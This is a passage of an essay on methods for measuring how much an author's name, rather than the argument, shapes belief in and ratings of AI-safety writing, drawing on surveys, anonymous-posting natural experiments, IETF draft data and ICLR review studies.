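Bigger surveys ask people in the field what influenced them over several years. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports one by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In 2023, it asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name in their own words the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and 20% named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Yudkowsky was the most frequently named writer (11%), followed by the philosophers Will MacAskill (5%), Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (4% each), and by Scott Alexander (3%).

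These figures show that people often credit writing with a change of career, which is a much larger effect than an upvote. But the category "Eliezer's writing" doesn't identify a particular argument, and would include both people who found one essay convincing and people who have long trusted everything Yudkowsky writes. A list of individual essays would be more useful, although many readers would struggle to say which one persuaded them.

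Bergal warns that the sample was ad hoc and came partly from organisations that run programmes for newcomers. Respondents also knew that a major funder of such programmes was asking. The form of the question can matter too. In the 2020 version of the survey, respondents first listed influences freely, then chose from 34 named ones. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the measures based on the named list, but 13th or 15th on those based on free answers. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by putting one organisation or text among their most important influences, then ranking above it another that they had left out the first time.

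Personal accounts add detail that percentages lack. Ryan Kidd, who directs the MATS research programme, told Bergal that Ord's book *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk. He ranked the book second, after the university group that had introduced him to AI safety. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. When Bergal asked Wu and Hobbhahn what had mattered most, both spoke mainly about people and programmes, and neither named the book he had been given. The books may have mattered less than their reputations suggest, or they may have started a process whose later steps were easier to remember.

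### Who answers and what they remember

All these surveys include only people who stayed long enough to answer. Suppose a famous author's essay has 1,000 readers and convinces 50 of them, while an unknown author's essay has 100 readers and convinces 10. A survey of the people convinced would find five times as many who credit the famous essay, although the unknown author's essay convinced twice the share of its readers. The famous essay gets more credit because more people read it, but the survey can't show this because it leaves out the readers who weren't convinced. Surveys could partly correct for this by also asking which texts people have read.

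Differences in recall probably widen the gap between the famous essay and the obscure one. If 80% of the 50 people convinced by the famous essay can still name it, but only 40% of the 10 convinced by the obscure one can, the survey will contain 40 mentions of the first and 4 of the second. People are also likely to credit an idea to its best-known advocate even if they first encountered it elsewhere.

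A story about one decisive text is also much easier to tell than what usually happens. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* includes an apology for its length, explaining that trial and error takes more words to describe than reading one resource and being convinced. Someone filling in a survey box will normally give the shorter account.

Embarrassment also affects the answers. Clarke thought "inside view" might have been so popular partly because it is cool to have one. A commenter suggested renaming the survey "Who do people claim to defer to?" and doubted that anonymity would solve the problem, since people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own. Underreporting deference would make authors seem less influential than they are, even though deferring to someone with a good track record can be reasonable.

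Some people do admit that they deferred to an author. Under Clarke's first post, one reader recalled that Yudkowsky's case for the dangers of AI had made sense to them in 2014 or 2015, but that they had mostly been deferring to him because he seemed so much smarter about such things. It isn't obvious that this was an author effect. If the reader judged Yudkowsky to be smart from his essays, the same essays published anonymously would have earned the same trust, so the trust came from the content. It becomes an author effect when the reader extends that trust to the next essay because his name is on it. A survey question about deference would pick up both kinds of trust.

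### Whether people know their own reasons

Even an honest respondent with a good memory may be wrong about what persuaded them. The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

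Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of authors' names. Students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a foreign accent and acted either warm or cold. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, although these were the same in both versions. The students denied that liking him had affected these ratings. Many who saw the cold version thought they disliked him because of his accent and mannerisms, when their dislike had actually lowered their ratings of both. Similarly, a machine learning researcher may think they dislike an unknown author's essay because it is "speculative", when it seems speculative because they don't know the author.

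Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their judgements by working out a plausible reason, much as an outside observer would. On a forum whose members value careful reasoning, the plausible reason for accepting a conclusion is that the argument was good. A commenter under Clarke's first post describes how this could happen when someone tells you how many years away AI is and gives technical reasons. You think you are responding to the reasons, but you are really using them as an excuse to defer to the speaker.

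Critics have narrowed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion without overturning it. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant in such experiments usually saw only one version. The researchers could compare the groups, but a student who had seen only the warm teacher could not know how the cold one would have come across. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts quite accurately while they are having them, but do worse when they have to explain them later. In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings study. A shopper who looks from left to right and switches whenever the next pair seems at least as good will often end up with the last one. That shopper chooses by apparent quality, as they report, and position matters only because it determines the order.

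These objections suggest better ways to ask. Readers could comment aloud while they read an essay, which would record remarks such as "she'd know, she has worked on this for years" before they have time to revise their reasons. They could also see several arguments under different names, giving them the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson's participants lacked. Thinking aloud would still miss any influence that readers don't notice at the time.

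### Asking before and after

A researcher can measure people's beliefs twice instead of asking them for reasons. The blinded rating experiment would do this with essays. Two studies of AI risk have already done it, but neither varied the name separately from the argument.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard talk. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Those 89 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose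 from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because respondents chose from ranges up to 20 points wide and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times.

People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. These results don't show whether the argument or Soares's name mattered more. Newcomers knew least about him, but they also knew least about the argument, and they had just watched a Harvard event present him as an authority. People who already knew his reputation may have adjusted their views to it years earlier. To separate the two effects, another audience would have to hear the same talk from an unknown speaker. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge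 that people may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after hearing the talk.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about technology by Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Field found no significant changes in belief.

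That doesn't rule out moderate effects. Of the 111 participants, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If changes in agreement had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, comparing two groups of 22 would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more on the five-point scale. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but only his name appeared on it, so a larger sample would have measured the combined effect of the text and the name more precisely without separating the two.

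In a study of alignment essays, readers should rate their belief before anyone asks them to defend it. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, points out that participants in earlier experiments explained the evidence for their belief before they first rated it. Explaining can reveal gaps in one's understanding, so it may have changed that first rating. To check this, the researchers had some participants rate the belief first.

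Another commenter under Clarke's first post suggested measuring deference with no argument at all. Respondents estimate the probability of a claim, hear someone else's estimate, and then estimate again. The other person could be an expert on the subject, a professor in a different field or a layperson. One could describe the change with a weight, w:

log-odds after = log-odds before + w × log-odds of the other person's estimate

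The commenter proposes that respondents with no other evidence should ideally multiply the two sets of odds, which means w = 1. Suppose respondents start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and hear an estimate of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The product is even odds, so they should move to 50%. If they do so for an expert but move only to 30% for a layperson, the weights are 1 and about 0.4. The expert's standing therefore adds about 0.6 to the weight when there is no argument to assess. Repeating the test with the expert's reasoning included would show how much of that difference remains.

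The ideal assumes that the other person's estimate comes from evidence the respondent doesn't already have. That is doubtful for AI timelines, where Clarke suspected that everyone's views might go back to the same ten or so people.

### Asking readers to restate the argument

Someone persuaded by an argument should be able to explain it. After giving their final rating, readers could close the essay and explain in a few sentences why its conclusion is supposed to follow. Graders who know neither the reader's rating nor the name on the essay would then judge the explanation. Readers should be asked for the argument itself, not its technical name, because they may agree with what an idea predicts without being familiar with the term. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term, yet 51% agreed with one of its predictions, that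 advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation.

A researcher's failure to restate an essay's argument is informative only if they read it recently. People often remember a conclusion long after forgetting the reasons for it, so someone who can't reconstruct an essay they read three years ago may still have followed it at the time. A good restatement doesn't prove much about whether the argument persuaded the reader, because a careful sceptic could produce one too.

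The test is more useful if readers are randomly assigned to see the author's name or not. Suppose 60% of readers in each group can restate the argument, but those who see the name end up 5 percentage points more confident in the conclusion. The name has then raised their confidence without any sign that it improved their understanding. If 75% of those who saw the name could restate the argument, part of the name's effect may have come from making them read more closely. As in the rating experiment, the analyst should keep all the readers in the comparison, including those who restated the argument badly.

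### Choice experiments

In the studies by Gates and Burns and by Field, each text had one author, so no analysis could separate the author's effect from the argument's. A choice experiment separates them by combining authors and arguments at random. Respondents see two short descriptions side by side, each with an argument and some information about who made it, and choose the one that gives them more reason to believe the conclusion. They then do the same with new pairs. Market researchers use this method to measure how much buyers care about price and brand, and political scientists use it to study what voters want in a candidate.

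Suppose each argument is either strong or weak, as independent experts have judged it, and each author is either well known or unknown. All four combinations are equally common. The invented figures below show how often respondents chose each one:

| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known author | 72% | 46% | 59% |
| Unknown author | 56% | 26% | 41% |
| Average | 64% | 36% | 50% |

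The effect of the author's name is the difference between the row averages, 59 − 41 = 18 points. The effect of the argument is the difference between the column averages, 64 − 36 = 28 points. The name adds slightly more to a weak argument (20 points) than to a strong one (16 points).

Suppose that well-known authors made all the strong arguments and unknown authors made all the weak ones. Respondents would see only the combinations in the top left and bottom right. Their choices would show that name and argument had a combined weight of 46 points, but not how much each contributed. Ordinary surveys of influential writing have much the same problem, because people can only report on the combinations that exist.

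As in any comparison of names, the author's weight depends on how far apart the two reputations are, and the argument's weight would shrink if the two arguments were nearly equal in strength. The figures therefore wouldn't show that arguments matter more than authors in general. A more informative study would use several levels of reputation and argument strength, and report how much better an unknown author's argument must be to win half the time.

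The method needs few people because each choice takes about a minute, so one person can make several. Detecting a weight of 5 points for the author would take about 1,600 choices, or ten each from 160 people, and somewhat more people if choices by the same person are similar. Describing authors in general terms, such as "a researcher with ten years in the field", would avoid the ethical problem of false names but leave out much of what a familiar name brings to mind.

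A larger drawback is that respondents see only a paragraph, so they may rely on the author's name more than they would after an hour with the full essay. They may also rely on it less, if they suspect that the experiment is about names. Adding details such as the topic, length and date would make its purpose harder to guess. The choices are also hypothetical, and someone who picks the unknown author's argument in a survey may still open the famous author's post first.

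The experiment could end by asking respondents how much the author affected their choices. If people who answered "not at all" had still picked the well-known author in 60% of the pairs where only the author differed, that would show their accounts are unreliable. If respondents' answers matched their choices, ordinary surveys of what persuaded people would deserve more trust than Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest.

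## What can anonymous posting and accidental anonymity show?

Unlike participants in a survey or experiment, readers of an anonymous forum post don't know that anyone is studying them, so they vote as they normally would. Some texts appear without a name because the author chose anonymity, and others by accident. If the reason is unrelated to the text's quality, an analyst can treat the missing name almost as if it had been assigned at random, which researchers call a natural experiment.

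In the ideal experiment, an author would write 40 posts of the same kind and toss a coin before publishing each one. Heads would put the post under the author's name, and tails would put it under a new account with no history. If the named posts averaged 90 karma and the others 50, the name would add about 40 points for this author. Skill couldn't explain the gap, because the same person wrote all the posts and didn't choose which ones to sign. The 40 points would include the effect of the name on how many people read a post, as well as on how they judged it. They would also include the head start that a veteran's post gets from its author's own heavier vote. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on an alignment forum.

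### Who posts from a throwaway account

On real forums, authors decide when to leave their names off, and their reasons are often related to what they are writing. This selection into anonymity was easy to see on the EA Forum in early 2023, when members argued about a wave of critical posts from "burner" accounts. *The Ethics of Posting* (2023), part of that argument, distinguishes real-name accounts, long-term pseudonyms, and burners, which are created for one purpose and then abandoned. Its author thought that people on the forum used burners mainly for accusations and attacks.

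*Why People Use Burner Accounts* (2023) explains one person's motives for posting anonymously. The writer worked at an organisation that received significant funding from Open Philanthropy, and feared that openly questioning the funder's grants could lead to blacklisting or lose the organisation its funding. Someone with a new idea for making AI systems safer rarely has such fears and usually wants the credit. Comparing burner posts with signed posts therefore mostly means comparing complaints about money and power with ordinary essays.

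Complaints attract attention whoever makes them. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* (2023), a short note about community drama, regrets that it will probably get more comments than its writer's careful posts about their actual work. *The Ethics of Posting* says that accusations from burners get upvotes and public sympathy. But burner posts also have disadvantages. One commenter in the debate thought most of them were regular opinions in a more hostile tone than average, and *The Ethics of Posting* advises readers to be especially sceptical of claims they can't check. If burner posts got as much karma as signed ones, it could mean that names don't matter, or that the appeal of a scandal had made up for the missing name.

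Even posts on the same subject are hard to compare. In one listing, the burner's post defending burners had 48 karma, and *The Ethics of Posting*, which a pseudonymous account posted a month later, had 63. A post dated 1 April that announced a meetup called "EA Burner Accounts Anonymous" had 135. These posts differ in position, tone and date as well as in the kind of account, so we can't tell from the karma how much any of the names affected it.

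An analyst also can't include a constant for each author, because nobody outside the forum's team could link a burner account to its owner's other posts. The number of authors is uncertain. *The Ethics of Posting* voices a suspicion that a large share of the recent burner accounts belonged to very few people. If five people wrote 30 burner posts, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 30.

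One burner user in the debate expected their posts to get much the same attention under their real name, because effective altruists judge posts on their merits. That is more plausible for texts whose arguments readers can check themselves. *The Ethics of Posting* cites a solution to an open mathematical problem, posted on the message board 4chan during a discussion about anime. Mathematicians accepted it and published it with credit to an anonymous 4chan poster. They could check every step, so a name would have added little. Many alignment essays combine an argument with the author's impressions of what AI companies are doing or what experts believe, and readers have good reason to ask whose impressions these are.

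### Pseudonyms that everyone recognises

A long-lived pseudonym earns its own reputation. Regular LessWrong readers know gwern from years of posts, so a post under that name isn't anonymous for this purpose. Comparing someone's pseudonymous posts with their real-name posts measures the difference between two reputations. Only the first few posts from a new pseudonym are nearly anonymous, and the pseudonyms people think to study are those whose early posts did well.

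Some readers also know who is behind a pseudonym. *Consider Changing Your Forum Username to Your Real Name* says that engaged members of the EA Forum seem to know who is behind many of the pseudonyms there. These members tend to have the most karma and the heaviest votes, so the people with the most influence on a post's score may know who wrote it even when most readers don't. In the replies to *The Ethics of Posting*, one reader gave an example of anonymous accusations that had led to someone's removal from the community. The post's author replied that insiders knew who had made the accusations, and doubted that they would have worked nearly as well otherwise.

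### Authors unmasked later

Sometimes the same readers judge a text without a name and then learn who wrote it. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, recount Robert Merton's story about Lord Rayleigh, who won the 1904 Nobel prize in physics. Rayleigh's name was missing from a manuscript, and a committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the committee learned that Rayleigh was the author, it decided that the paper had merit.

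The text stayed the same, but the committee had read it twice and may have been more careful the second time. People also have little reason to retell a story in which the verdict didn't change. An analyst could avoid this selection bias by collecting every case on a forum where an anonymous author was later identified, and comparing the votes before and after. But old posts get few votes, news of who wrote them brings in new readers, and authors are more likely to claim an anonymous post that did well. As with prizes and other changes in reputation after publication, the analyst would need to compare these posts with similar ones whose authors stayed anonymous.

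### Contests that withhold names

Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs a yearly review contest that hides every entrant's name, so entrants don't choose whether to be anonymous. The *Book Review Contest Rules 2026* (2026) require them to give their names in a form but leave their names and any hint of their identity out of the review. Alexander hides the column of names before reading. He wants to keep his friends and "Internet semi-famous people" from having an advantage, so entrants whom neither he nor his readers know may mention personal experiences.

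Readers choose about ten finalists by vote, although Alexander may use up to a quarter of the places to favour unusual categories. He then publishes one finalist a week, and readers vote again. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) introduces a finalist as the work of a reader who will stay anonymous until voting ends. In the previous year's final, which had 13 entries, Alexander also asked people not to look at the prediction market until they had voted (Astral Codex Ten, *Vote In The 2025 Non-Book Review Contest*, 2025). These rules protect voters from the influence of one another's opinions as well as the author's name.

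The contest measures content, K(t, none, r), for many authors at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* (2025) reports that two of the 13 finalists had also been finalists the year before, which suggests that some people write essays this audience likes whether or not it knows who they are. One of them, Edward Nevraumont, thought he couldn't have written his second entry without the harsh feedback on his first. His case shows that skill can change between entries, so an author constant can't capture all of it. Inexperienced writers could also become finalists. Another finalist told Astral Codex Ten's readers that the entry was their first long essay and had taken them ten hours to write.

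Anonymous entries still varied in how many readers they drew. One 2025 entry, about a kind of orgy, attracted unusually many readers and ratings. Its author had a following as a podcaster, but the title is a likelier explanation. People may likewise credit an author's name for a forum post's readership when the cause is an enticing title. The anonymity is also imperfect. Philosophybear writes in *I’ve Solved Content Discovery!* that entrants get friends to vote for them even though they aren't supposed to.

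philosophybear used the 2025 entries to test whether language models can predict what readers like. Two Claude models scored 57 of the essays by comparing them in pairs, and their average ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Unlike karma, ratings from a nameless contest don't include the effect of names, so they are a better test of a grader. The figure may not apply to other sets of essays, because the sample left out entries over 8,000 words and took a much larger share of the top 50 than of the rest.

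Contest records could also show how strongly reputation correlates with quality. The earlier example of a noisy grade assumed a correlation of 0.5. The organiser of a contest judged without names still has every entrant's name, and could correlate the blind ratings with how well known the entrants were beforehand. If that correlation were 0.3 and the ratings had a reliability of 0.67, the correlation between reputation and true quality would be about 0.37 (0.3 divided by the square root of 0.67). The estimate would apply only to people who enter contests, and famous writers have less to gain from entering. An alignment contest with the same rules would be more relevant than one on books and schools.

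None of this measures the effect of an author's name, because voters see each essay only without one. Measuring that effect requires showing readers some texts with their authors' names and comparable texts without them.

### Names hidden behind "et al."

This happened by accident at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and an email announces each new one with its title, authors and abstract. From 1999, the clerks who typed these emails sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al.", mostly when drafts piled up before a meeting. The names still appeared on the draft's first page, so the change mainly affected people deciding what to open, much as removing bylines from a forum's front page would.

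Simcoe and Waguespack studied 3,719 drafts that people submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003. They classed a draft's authors as high-status if any of them had ever chaired an IETF working group, a position similar to editing a journal. The emails omitted a chair's name for 127 of the drafts.

Simply comparing these with drafts by named chairs would be misleading, because drafts that arrive in a busy week may get less attention or be less polished. They therefore subtracted the drop in publication that went with "et al." when no chair was involved. Their simplest model implies these publication rates:

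| Authors | Names in the email | Names behind "et al." | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chair | 5.5% | 0.5% | −5.0 |
| At least one chair | 15.5% | 3.9% | −11.6 |

When the email names the chair, a submission with a chair among its authors is 10 percentage points more likely to be published than one without. Hiding the name reduces that difference by 6.6 points, or about two-thirds. The final version of the paper, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the reduction at up to three-quarters.

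These shares rest on few publications. About five of the 127 drafts with a hidden chair were published, compared with the 13 the model would predict if hiding a chair were no worse than hiding anyone else. The result also depends on measuring the drop in percentage points. Drafts without a chair had only 5.5 points to lose and lost about 91% of them, while drafts with a chair lost 75% of theirs. If a busy week cuts everyone's chances by the same proportion, the table shows no extra penalty for hiding a chair.

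Controls for the date and for how soon the next meeting was partly address this objection. With them added, "et al." no longer had a clear effect on other authors' drafts, but hiding authors with many earlier publications still lowered the chance of publication. Hiding a chair then made no separate difference, probably because chairs tend to have published a lot. A name conveys an author's experience, influence and past quality, and the accident hid all three at once.

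The same accident had no detectable effect on 1,326 drafts that working groups had adopted, often after commissioning them. About 47% of these were published. Drafts with a chair as an author had an even larger advantage here than among individual drafts, but hiding the chair's name didn't reduce it. An analyst who had only a regression of publication on status would have inferred a large effect of reputation even though the name apparently had none, and a karma regression could be wrong in the same way.

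Simcoe and Waguespack attribute the difference to attention. The IETF received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages, so people had to choose what to read. Individual drafts by chairs came up on more email lists than other drafts, and hiding the chair's name removed about two-thirds of that advantage in the simplest model. The estimates for email replies and revisions also suggested less attention, but less clearly. Working-group drafts got attention anyway. LessWrong receives a similar number of posts (about ten a day, by philosophybear's estimate), so a name may matter most there when few people have opened a post, and less once moderators have curated it.

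They also checked whether readers were wrong to rely on names. If readers judged chairs' drafts more leniently, the ones that were published should be worse on average and get fewer citations. Within the IETF, chairs' documents got more citations than others. Citations from patents showed no clear difference. Academic articles cited chairs' documents less, but whether that difference was statistically significant depended on which other variables the model included. They tentatively conclude that names were a useful guide to quality. Citations from inside the IETF could reflect status, so the patent citations are better evidence, but they are also consistent with no difference.

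### Preprints that reveal the authors

Machine learning authors often choose to give up their anonymity. ICLR, the conference whose reviews Tran and colleagues analysed, hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post their papers on arXiv first. A reviewer who searches for the title can then find out who wrote the paper.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 10,297 submissions from 2018 to 2022 to study how early posting affects acceptance. They paired 1,486 papers that had appeared on arXiv before the review deadline with papers that hadn't, matching on 18 characteristics such as topic, length, and the authors' citations and institutions. The early papers were accepted about 10 percentage points more often. But over three years they also received 2.13 times as many citations as their matches, so they were probably better papers.

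To adjust for this, Elazar and colleagues used a negative control outcome, which is an outcome that quality affects but early posting doesn't. They chose whether a paper became highly cited within a fixed time of its first appearance. Suppose papers posted early are accepted 10 points more often and are also 8 points more likely to become highly cited. Subtracting the 8 points attributed to quality leaves 2 for early posting. In seven of nine versions of the analysis, the remaining effect was under 4 points. Two of the stricter versions, based on the top quarter and the top tenth of papers by three-year citations, gave −2.6 and +2.2 points, neither significant.

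The subtraction assumes that quality raises both outcomes by the same number of points and that posting early doesn't itself bring citations. If early posting does bring citations, for example because the first group to post an idea gets credit for it, the method subtracts too much and underestimates the effect. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this second assumption.

A small average effect is also compatible with strong favouritism, because gains for well-known authors and losses for others can cancel out. If reputation matters, early posting should help well-known authors more. Before the adjustment for quality, the estimated benefit was 2.4 points for the top ten institutions, 12.1 for those ranked 11 to 100, and 12.2 for the rest, which is the opposite pattern. When authors are grouped by citations instead and the estimates are adjusted for quality, one version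 gives −4.6 points for those with fewer than 500 citations and a little over 2 for everyone else, which fits favouritism better. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so five years of data weren't enough to show whether well-known authors benefit more.

### Two slopes at ICLR 2026

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues, whose experiment with AI reviewers also found an effect of author descriptions, tested this directly on a larger sample of 18,789 rated submissions to ICLR 2026. They counted a paper as open if it had appeared on arXiv before review began on 10 October 2025, and as blind if it hadn't appeared by the time of the decisions. They excluded papers posted in between. Of the 13,726 papers that received a decision, 5,189 were open and 6,700 were blind.

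Their model allows for the possibility that well-known authors write better papers:

expected rating = quality expected at the author's reputation + γ × reputation as the reviewer perceives it

A reviewer who can't see the authors assumes an average reputation, so the second term is the same for every blind paper. Ratings of blind papers still rise with reputation, but only because quality does. For open papers, the second term rises with reputation too. Subtracting the blind slope from the open slope therefore gives γ, the effect of the name. If γ is positive, openness raises the ratings of authors with above-average reputations and lowers the ratings of those with below-average ones.

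For reputation, they mainly used the authors' institutions, which they placed in ten tiers. Universities got their tier from a world ranking, and a language model graded the companies. A paper's several authors can be combined in different ways, so the study reports three versions:

| Reputation of | Blind slope | Open slope | Difference (γ) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.306 |
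| Most reputed author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Average of the authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

The slopes are in rating points per tier, on a scale from 0 to 10. When a paper's tier is averaged across its authors, moving from the bottom tier to the top goes with about 0.64 more points for open papers and 0.45 for blind ones. The difference of 0.19 points, about 30% of the open slope, would be the effect of the names. Most of the advantage of well-known institutions therefore remains even when reviewers have no preprint to find. Only the result using the average across authors would remain significant after the usual correction for three tests (0.008 × 3 = 0.024).

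The trends for citation counts and similar measures mostly went in the same direction, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test them because the data covered too few authors. They also found that reputation mattered most for papers near the borderline between rejection and acceptance. This is less informative than it sounds, because most papers are near the borderline, so a small increase in ratings, whatever its cause, moves more papers past a threshold there.

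### Does quality rise equally in both groups?

The subtraction works only if quality rises with reputation by the same amount among open and blind papers. Suppose names have no effect on reviewers, but well-known laboratories post their strongest papers early and hold back the weaker ones, while little-known authors post everything early to get noticed. The quality gap between the two kinds of author would then be larger among open papers than among blind ones, and the difference would appear in the analysis as an effect of names. A difference of only 0.021 points per tier would account for the whole result.

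Matched early preprints got 2.13 times as many citations, which shows that authors don't choose at random which papers to post. This biases the estimate only if the difference in quality between open papers and the rest changes with reputation, because the regression can allow for a constant difference. Zhao and colleagues cite the small effect of early preprints on acceptance as support for splitting the papers this way, but a small average effect doesn't show that reputation and quality are related in the same way in both groups.

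The groups also differ in their authors' universities, whose average rank was 343 for open papers and 427 for blind ones. If quality rises faster between tiers 3 and 1 than between tiers 10 and 8, a group with more authors near the top will have a steeper slope even if nobody looks at names.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that authors who post early aren't a random sample, and describe the gap as an upper bound on the effect of reputation. But the bias could also make the gap too small, because well-known authors may post everything early out of habit while unknown authors post only their best work, which would flatten the slope for open papers. Many reviewers of open papers never look for the preprint, and some reviewers of blind papers recognise the authors anyway. If 40% of the reviewers of open papers knew who the authors were and none of the others did, the effect on those who knew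 would be about 0.05 points per tier (0.021/0.4), not 0.021. In November 2025, a software bug exposed authors' identities at ICLR and other conferences. Because the study uses final ratings, some reviewers of blind papers could have learned the names before their ratings became final.

The experiment with AI reviewers holds the paper fixed, so differences in quality can't explain why four of the five models (all but GPT-5.6 Sol) scored the paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher for the author with the strongest reputation than for the one with the weakest. The effect is in the same direction as in the human data, but its size isn't comparable, because the prompt described the author as having either a limited publication record or over 100,000 citations. A human reviewer would have to look for a preprint and then judge a list of names.

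The models were also imperfect substitutes for reviewers. Their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the human ones and stayed closer to the middle of the scale. For example, papers that the human reviewers had rated 2.7 got between 4.3 and 5.6. The study also reports two different figures for the average gap between the most and least reputed authors, 0.32 and 0.18, under what appear to be the same instructions and input. In any case, the simulation can't test the assumption that the human result depends on, that quality rises equally with reputation among the open and blind papers.

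A better test would use authors who submitted several papers to ICLR. An analyst could compare the ratings of papers each author posted early with the ratings of those they kept blind, and check whether the difference is larger for well-known authors. This is close to the ideal case of one author publishing with and without a name, except that authors still choose which papers to post early. To reduce this problem, the analyst could look for authors whose choice depended on something like a company's approval process.

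The same comparison for alignment papers alone would be much less precise. If 500 of the 18,789 submissions were about alignment, the standard error would be about six times as large, or roughly 0.05 points per tier, which is more than twice the effect that Zhao and colleagues estimate for the whole conference.
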